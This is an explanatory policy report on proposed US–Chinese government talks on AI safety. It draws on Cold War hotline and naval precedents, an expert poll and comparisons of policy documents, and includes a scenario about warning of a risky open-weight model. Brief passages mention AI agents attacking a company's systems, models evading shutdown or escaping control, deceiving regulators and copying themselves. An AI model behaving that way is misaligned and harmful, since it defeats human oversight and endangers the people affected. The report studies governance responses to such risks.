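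The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 changed behaviour more directly. In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships followed each other closely, pointed guns at each other and sometimes collided. The agreement required ships to keep clear of each other's formations and not to simulate attacks, and set out signals for explaining what they were doing. Naval officers from both sides met each year to review the past year's incidents. Dangerous encounters became less common, and the meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, when much other contact broke down.

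| Feature | Hotline, 1963 | Incidents at Sea, 1972 | AI incident channel, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who uses it | National leaders | Naval officers | Not announced |
| What it covers | Any emergency | Dangerous behaviour by ships and aircraft | "Incidents", undefined |
| How the sides keep it in use | Hourly tests | Yearly meetings | Not announced |
| Limits on weapons or AI | None | None | None |

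The naval agreement also had limits, because rules that prevent accidents can't stop a government that wants a confrontation. In 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea to protest against their presence.

The 1972 agreement worked partly because the US and Soviet navies both wanted to protect their own ships and could see what the other was doing, such as whether a destroyer had come too close. A government whose network is under attack by an AI agent may not know who built the agent, whether anybody ordered the attack or even that AI was involved. An AI version of the agreement would therefore need a way to identify agents, or at least a duty to help trace them. It might begin with a few simple rules that each country could apply to its own companies, such as keeping hacking tests disconnected from the internet.

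American and Chinese military officers already have similar channels. They still meet under the 1998 maritime agreement, and in 2014 they added rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that they met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, while Trump was in Shenzhen, and reviewed how well each side had followed those rules. A separate group on crisis communication had met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. The September summit had promised faster work on military crisis communications (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)), which led to at least one meeting within six weeks. These groups could discuss a false alarm caused by military AI sooner than a new AI channel could, although they would not normally deal with a private company's chatbot.

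### Whether to start before a crisis

Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need to be in the habit of talking before such a crisis comes. The Cold War precedents support their argument only in part. They show the value of having a channel in place before the next emergency, since the hotline was almost four years old when Johnson needed it in 1967. But both the hotline and the naval agreement followed frightening events, so they don't show that rivals will build a serious channel before anything has gone badly wrong.

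A much smaller incident may have pushed the AI dialogue forward. Trump and Xi agreed to the dialogue in May, but officials turned to a specific warning system only after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. The next incident might persuade officials to define the terms they have left vague, but it might also come at a worse time, such as during a confrontation over Taiwan, when Beijing has tended to suspend talks.

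Cooperation on disease is a more direct test of early contact. After the SARS outbreak of 2003, the American and Chinese disease-control agencies built a close working relationship, and American specialists worked in Beijing. When COVID-19 appeared, the heads of the two agencies spoke by phone within days. But the relationship did not secure access to the site or the data. China did not accept an American offer in early January 2020 to send a team, and the first American experts went to Wuhan only in February, with a WHO mission.

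The United States had also let the relationship decline. Reuters reported in March 2020 that the American agency had cut its staff in China from about 47 to 14 over the previous three years, and that an American specialist who trained Chinese outbreak investigators had left in July 2019. Nobody can know whether she would have learned of the new virus sooner than WHO did. Still, preparation helps in a crisis only if governments keep funding it between crises, when it seems to produce nothing.

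There is little sign so far that talks have made the United States hold back, though critics fear that they will, and that China will use them to delay. Washington tightened its chip rules three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Trump continued to reject new international regulation while he was there. The United States has given up little because the talks have required little of either country. Chris McGuire, who wants talks to constrain Chinese AI development, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship can bear at present, but that dialogue can still help each government understand the risks and build some confidence (VOA).

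The larger risk is that governments hold talks instead of acting. The US government can require DNA suppliers to screen their orders without waiting for China, and the Chinese government can require companies to test a model for biological risks before publishing its weights. Early talks would do harm if either government postponed such a measure because of them. Neither is known to have done so, and the American screening policy was overdue long before the dialogue began.

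Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told The Straits Times that frequent summits become valuable when they enable officials to settle disputes without the presidents. By that standard, the AI talks have barely started, because they depend on Trump and Xi, who met three times in 2026, and on two economic officials with many other duties. A small permanent staff that exchanged test messages every week and warnings about minor incidents as they arose would cost almost nothing. If one side stopped answering, the other would find out during a test instead of an emergency.

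## Expert judgement on what the talks should cover

In September, the US and Chinese governments announced that they would hold a dialogue to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, but they did not specify topics. Bessent has since named two subjects he expects the talks to include, testing models before release and keeping human judgement in command. Former officials and researchers have proposed more detailed agendas. They mostly agree on which dangers matter but disagree on how much each government should ask of the other.

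### A poll of 13 people

Shortly before the September summit, Kimmel published a poll of two small groups. The first was seven former US officials who had taken part in official talks with China under Obama, Trump or Biden. The second was six people who worked on AI safety or took part in unofficial dialogues about it. Everyone rated 12 possible topics from 1 to 5, once for feasibility (the chance that government talks would make meaningful progress) and once for value (the topic's importance for reducing serious risks from advanced AI).

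Four topics scored highest on the two ratings combined: AI help with chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons; biosecurity controls on models; risks from non-state actors; and nuclear risk. Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable, but the former officials were less hopeful about achieving it. They rated only two topics above 50% for feasibility, nuclear risk and using new AI models to repair weaknesses in open-source software.

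Biology therefore ranks near the top even though the people who had negotiated with Chinese officials gave it no better than an even chance. Its perceived importance and the other group's optimism raised its rank. On its own, the combined ranking makes biological talks look easier than the former officials think they would be.

Thirteen people are too few to rank the topics precisely. If the seven officials' ratings of a topic typically varied by about one point, the margin of error around their average would be about 0.9 points in either direction, on a scale only four points wide. That calculation also assumes a random sample, but Kimmel recruited professional contacts and people they recommended. The former officials were all American, so their answers are weak evidence of what Beijing would accept.

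The gap between the groups is more informative than the ranking, but it has two possible explanations. Former officials have watched talks collapse, which may have made them realistic or just weary. People who join unofficial dialogues probably believed in dialogue already. The poll is most useful as a list of topics that some experienced people think are worth trying.

### What official documents have in common

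Kimmel took some of the topics from *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025), in which Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues compared 30 Chinese and 14 American policy documents, including regulations, technical standards and company reports. They read the documents in their original languages, marked 430 passages about particular risks or ways of managing them, and then judged how far the two countries' views overlapped.

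| Overlap | Risks | Ways of managing them |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Unreliable systems; too little information for users | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity; bias | Testing models; outside audits; registration; labelling AI-made content |
| Weak | Loss of privacy | Risk assessments; legal liability; limits on data and computing power |

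Within "dangerous capabilities", they found fairly strong overlap on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, although the Chinese documents mentioned these less often. A 2024 draft of one Chinese safety standard referred to chemical and biological weapons, but a later draft removed the reference. A test by a state-linked Chinese institute classed hazardous chemicals as illegal content, along with gambling and pornography.

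The American documents focused instead on how much a model adds to what someone could do with the internet. Officials from both countries could therefore say that they test for biological risk, while one side checks whether a model produces forbidden text and the other checks whether it makes a person more capable. A model could pass the first test and fail the second. In talks about testing, the two sides would have to settle this difference before comparing scores.

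The comparison is also dated. Siddiqui and colleagues collected the documents in April 2024, and 161 of the 189 American passages came from the executive branch, many of them from the Biden order on AI. Trump has since revoked that order, while China has issued a 2025 framework that warns about terrorists using AI to learn about weapons. Siddiqui and colleagues also caution that talks wouldn't necessarily do the most good where the two countries already agree. Both want reliable software, for example, but agreeing on that would do little to prevent a pandemic.

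Some experts recommend that the two governments discuss tests for dangerous capabilities and ways to keep advanced AI from non-state actors. One reason is that both countries worry about the theft of model weights. This shared concern helps only with closed models, because nobody needs to steal published weights.

### What unofficial dialogues have proposed

Kimmel cites a count of 12 unofficial dialogues on AI between China and the West. Their participants can agree to more than officials can because they commit only themselves.

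The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together scientists from China and Western countries, have gone furthest. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) quotes the participants' warning that unsafe AI may pose "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes", through misuse or loss of control. In 2023 participants asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. The next year they proposed "red lines" that AI systems should never cross, including deceiving regulators and copying themselves without human involvement. These statements show that some prominent scientists in China and the West share the most serious concerns, but scientists who don't share them have little reason to attend.

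A smaller group has focused on biology. INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025) came from a dialogue that the Geneva-based organisation runs with the Center for a New American Security. The dialogue mainly concerns military AI, but it gained a working group on AI and biology in 2024. Fourteen organisations, including Johns Hopkins University's health security centre, Tianjin University's biosecurity centre and a laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, endorsed the group's 20 recommendations.

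Several of the recommendations would fill gaps in current arrangements. Each government would name an official technical contact for AI and biological risks and share information about threats. Screening policies would cover makers of machines that produce DNA on site, as well as firms that sell DNA by mail. Governments would also consider limiting access to the weights of some models trained on large amounts of sensitive biological data. Testers would use harmless substitutes to check whether a model's advice works, and would avoid making anything dangerous in a laboratory for that purpose.

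The Chinese endorsements are a modest but useful sign that people can support these ideas publicly in China, though they don't commit any ministry. The text is also easier to endorse because it often asks governments only to "consider" or "explore" a measure.

### The narrow agenda

Most proposals for the official talks begin with some combination of biological misuse, methods for testing models and notice of serious incidents. Their supporters disagree about what the talks should produce.

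MacCarthy and Schonander ask for the least. They want technical experts from both governments to meet regularly and share methods for finding and reducing a few well-defined risks. Neither side would offer anything in return for the other's restraint. The talks would not even aim for shared norms, though in May the two endorsed in Tech Policy Press a proposal by Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution that included non-binding safety guidelines. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls this general approach "AI safety in parallel" and thinks binding agreements with real force are probably impossible at present.

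In *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, Christina Knight and Scott Singer propose that the two countries share how they look for dangers but not what they find. Officials could compare ways of organising a "red team", a group that attacks a model to expose its weaknesses. They could also discuss how to run laboratory trials with harmless tasks and how to design filters that block dangerous requests without turning away legitimate scientists.

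Paul Triolo wants the talks to create a way of managing crises, with red lines on hacking, biosecurity, military escalation, the theft of models and use by non-state actors. Chris McGuire trusts Beijing less than Triolo does but wants the agreements to go further. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he predicts that Beijing will not negotiate in good faith, so he would combine a narrow dialogue with maximum pressure through export controls. He hopes this will eventually lead to agreements that put some limits on Chinese AI development and modest limits on American capabilities.

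Chinese specialists suggest a similar range of topics. Xiao begins with misuse by non-state groups and suggests emergency contact points, a joint technical working group and voluntary lists of unacceptable AI-enabled cyberattacks. Cai Cuihong, of Fudan University in Shanghai, supports exchanging test methods and incident reports, but only on equal terms. AI Safety in China quotes her as rejecting any arrangement in which China is "folded passively" into frameworks that the United States defines alone.

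| Proposal | What the talks should produce | What they should avoid |
|---|---|---|
| MacCarthy and Schonander | Regular exchange of tests and safeguards | Negotiation; a treaty; pressure on China to close its models |
| Knight and Singer | Common practice in testing and safeguards | Details of how models work or how to misuse them |
| Triolo | A crisis mechanism with agreed red lines | Arms control |
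| McGuire | Some limits on China and modest ones on the United States | Bargaining over export controls |
| Xiao | Contact points, a working group and voluntary lists | A sweeping framework |
| Cai | Equal exchange on tests, incidents and early warning | American-defined rules; a club of a few powers |
| Sun Chenghao | More detailed rules on AI and nuclear weapons, joined by other nuclear powers | A total ban on AI in nuclear command systems |

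The best argument for the narrow agenda is that most of its benefits don't depend on trust. If Chinese testers learn to run better trials of how much a model helps people do dangerous biological work, a Chinese developer might notice a danger before publishing a model that anyone can download. That would make Americans safer even if China gave nothing back, so someone who thinks Beijing is a dishonest partner can still support sharing the knowledge.

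The main weakness of the narrow agenda is that a shared test is of little use if a model fails it and the developer publishes the weights anyway. MacCarthy and Schonander would discuss how to make open models safer, but they oppose using the talks to press China to restrict them, partly because the United States doesn't restrict its own. The agenda therefore depends on each government being willing to stop a dangerous release at home.

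### The broad agenda

A broader agenda would add loss of control, limits on AI development and military uses of AI. The main argument for it is that governments can often improve safeguards against misuse after an early failure, but might get no second chance with a system that escaped human control. Agreements on limits also take years to negotiate, so governments that wait for proof that such systems are dangerous may start talking too late.

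The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a prominent Chinese foreign policy think tank, warned in an essay before the May summit that loss of control of AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises. It argued that only China and the United States had the capacity and influence to lead other countries towards an effective framework.

Limits on development look like the least achievable part of the broad agenda. Siddiqui and colleagues found only weak overlap on controlling data and computing power. Chan told AFP, in a report carried by The Straits Times, that "a grand bargain, or some kind of arms control treaty" was very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Kimmel adds that China seems to be racing to match American nuclear forces rather than negotiate while it is behind, and may do the same with AI.

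Some military topics may be easier to agree on. Before the Geneva meeting of 2024, Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue* proposed an early agreement that only humans should decide to launch nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi affirmed much the same principle that November. Nuclear risk was also one of the two topics that Kimmel's former officials considered feasible. Parts of the broad agenda may therefore be easier than the narrow one, because each side gives up little by making a statement about nuclear launches but would give up a great deal by accepting a limit on training.

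Sun, of Tsinghua University, would build on that statement by bringing in other nuclear powers, such as Britain, France and Russia, and working out more detailed rules for assessing and controlling the risks. He thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic, so the two sides would have to agree which uses were unacceptable. It is much harder, for instance, to decide whether AI may help detect an incoming missile than to agree that AI may not launch one.

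### Moving from one agenda to the other

Narrow talks could prepare officials for broader ones because much of the practical work is the same. A team that has agreed on how to measure the biological help a model gives already knows how to define a task, choose a comparison and score the result. It could use that experience to test whether a model tries to evade shutdown. A contact who receives warnings about hacking by AI agents could also be warned about an agent that its developer can no longer stop.

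Xiao's proposed scenario exercises would be an inexpensive intermediate step. Officials could work through a fictional accident, together or separately, and compare what they would have done. They might discover, before a real emergency, that each side would wait for the other to call first.

Critics fear this kind of progression. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* supports talking but warns that dialogue can turn into binding constraints, which weaken the countries that honour them and help those that don't. This is a good reason to reject limits that nobody can check, but a weaker reason to reject all limits. The two governments could begin with commitments that outsiders can verify. Anyone with enough computers can test a published model, for example, so outsiders would discover fairly quickly if either side broke a promise not to publish models that fail an agreed biological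 test. A secret training run is much harder to detect, so limits on training should come later.

### Knowledge the talks could give away

*Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) describes two ways unofficial talks could help a rival. Participants might pass on knowledge about building more powerful AI or reveal how capable their country's AI already is. The same dangers apply to official talks.

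The first is hard to avoid entirely because some safety methods also make models more useful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people rate a model's answers and developers use the ratings to train it. This makes the model less likely to behave badly, but also better at doing what its user wants. Guest and Williams therefore prefer topics that add little to a model's abilities, such as preventing accidents when several AI systems interact.

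Experts can reveal capabilities through the topics they raise, even if they disclose no technical facts. If American experts suddenly insist on discussing AI-designed weapons, their Chinese counterparts may conclude that an unreleased American model can design them. A fixed agenda would reduce this problem, because if both sides discussed the same list of dangers at every meeting, including biology would not reveal what either side's models can do.

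Notes from a meeting about biology could also help an attacker. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, would exclude from the talks specialist biological knowledge and the questions testers use to draw out sensitive information. He also wants the US government to consult AI companies about what it can safely reveal, while remembering that the companies have their own interests.

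These proposals suggest the following division, although officials would have to judge individual cases:

| Subject | Suitable for sharing | Better kept back |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of models | Trial design, harmless substitute tasks, scoring rules | Questions that produce dangerous answers, and the answers themselves |
| Incidents | Type, severity, date and response | Details that would let someone repeat the incident |
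| DNA screening | How firms check customers and handle suspicious orders | Designs that got past the software |
| Safeguards | General designs for filters and limits on use | How companies protect their weights |
| Models | Published results and known limitations | Weights, training methods and access to unreleased systems |

Access to models has already caused friction. Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos so they could fix weaknesses in their software, and the programme grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries. None was Chinese. MacCarthy and Schonander report that Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. Triolo calls such access "politically radioactive" in the United States.

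Sharing repairs would avoid some of this difficulty. Chinese and American organisations use much of the same open-source software. A company that finds a flaw can send the repair to the program's maintainers, and users in both countries can install it without access to the model. This may help explain why Kimmel's former officials considered software repair one of the two feasible topics, although they also had reason to doubt that the close cooperation it requires would last.

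### Delay and bargaining over chips

Talks can also serve governments that do not intend to act. Kimmel notes that either side may want to have something to announce after a difficult summit, or to look responsible. Critics suspect China of stalling.

Delay does much less harm under the narrow agenda than under the broad one. If the two sides only exchange information, neither has to hold back development during the talks, so a partner that stalls gains little. If the United States paused development while negotiating a joint limit, every extra month would help China catch up. Officials could guard against empty talks by asking at each session what the other government had changed at home since the last one. If several sessions passed without an answer, they would have good reason to expect less from the talks.

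Export controls on chips are the more immediate problem because China badly wants the United States to relax them. PBS's *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China* describes Beijing protesting American restrictions at the 2024 talks. A commentary from Fudan University on the May 2026 summit discusses advanced chips before any other issue.

Singer calls the possible trade "chips for safety" and rejects it, as do MacCarthy and Schonander. The objection is strong, because the United States would hand over chips it could not take back in return for promises it might not be able to check. The chips would also help Chinese companies build more powerful models, which could increase the danger the promises were meant to reduce.

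The trade may not appeal to Beijing. According to AsiaOne, Bessent told CNBC in November that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced American chips it could then buy under licence. If so, permission to buy more would be worth little. Beijing would presumably want better chips, which Washington is least willing to sell.

Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* reports that some experts think successful talks require firm or tighter controls, while others think they require looser ones. Xiao more modestly asks both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a session.

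The Shenzhen summit offers some evidence that new controls need not end the talks. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that Washington tightened its chip rules three days before the summit, yet the Chinese account still included a promise of more cooperation on AI. But the summit is weak evidence for McGuire's stronger claim that pressure will change Beijing's calculations on safety. AsiaOne reports that, according to Bessent, Xi agreed there to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but the Chinese account doesn't mention this, and nothing shows that the chip rules caused it.

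The same article quotes the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero as saying that China needs to stop the "spiral of additional export controls". If she is right about Beijing's motives, chips influence the talks even when they are not on the agenda. The narrow agenda is probably still workable, since sharing a test method does not depend on who may buy which chip, but talks on limiting training would have to cover chips.

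### An example: a dangerous finding after release

Suppose an American company publishes an open-weight model in March. In May its staff find strong signs that the model guides beginners through difficult laboratory work much better than any other model people can download. Nobody is known to have misused it.

The new US–Chinese channel may not cover this case. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which refer to a channel for "incidents". A dangerous discovery may not count as an incident if nothing has gone wrong yet. The two sides would need to say explicitly that certain findings require a warning.

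They would then need a threshold. Waiting for proof from a laboratory trial would take too long, because copies of the model would have spread widely by the time the trial finished. Researchers would need about 280 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in novices' success rate from 5% to 15%. That is nearly twice as many as in the Active Site trial, which took its organisers more than a year.

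Two levels of warning would help. A company would send an early notice if a downloadable model did far better than others on an agreed set of written tests and outside specialists judged its advice sound. It would send a confirmed notice if a trial with harmless tasks then showed a large effect. Some early notices would be false alarms, since models have done better on written tests than at helping novices in the lab. Each early notice should therefore state how confident the senders are and when they will update it.

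| Who tells whom | What they say | Where it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The company tells the US government's testing centre, CAISI | The full findings, in confidence | The company fears lawsuits or lost sales and stays silent |
| CAISI tells a designated national official | Its own assessment and how certain it is | Agencies argue over who may decide |
| That official tells a Chinese counterpart | The model and version, the general type of danger, the level of confidence and the steps taken | Officials keep the finding secret, or nobody in Beijing answers |
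| Each government tells its developers, DNA suppliers and health agencies | Only what each needs in order to act | The warning leaks and draws attackers to the model |

The message to Beijing would ask China to check whether its own developers were about to publish something similar. It would leave out the test questions, the model's answers and the name of any organism. China could not remove the danger, because neither government can recall the copies of the first model. The realistic gains are preventing a second release, persuading websites to stop hosting the first model and having DNA suppliers examine orders more carefully for a time.

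The third step is probably the weakest at present. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that both governments lack the "bureaucratic scaffolding" to develop and carry out agreements on AI. The national contacts that INHR recommends would provide part of it. They would need authority to send an early notice without first getting approval from a president or a trade negotiator.

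Reversing the countries makes the case harder. CAISI already tests Chinese models, so it might find the danger before the Chinese developer did. After the release of Kimi K3, Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions against Chinese AI companies, so Beijing might suspect that an American safety warning was an attack on a competitor. If both countries had already agreed on how to design the test, a Chinese institute could repeat it with its own questions, without trusting CAISI or seeing its dangerous material.

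If the model is closed, the company can restrict it immediately, and a warning to Beijing might reveal an ability that China did not know about. It would be reasonable to fix the model first and inform China afterwards, unless someone had stolen the weights or customers abroad had already received the dangerous help. Security researchers often do the same, waiting for a repair before they publish a software flaw.

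A person who misused the open model might live in neither country and order DNA from a supplier in a third country. A warning shared only between Washington and Beijing would not reach that supplier. Passing the warning to every government would reach more suppliers but make a leak more likely. The two countries might therefore send other governments a shorter notice, asking for closer screening of DNA orders for a few months without naming the model.
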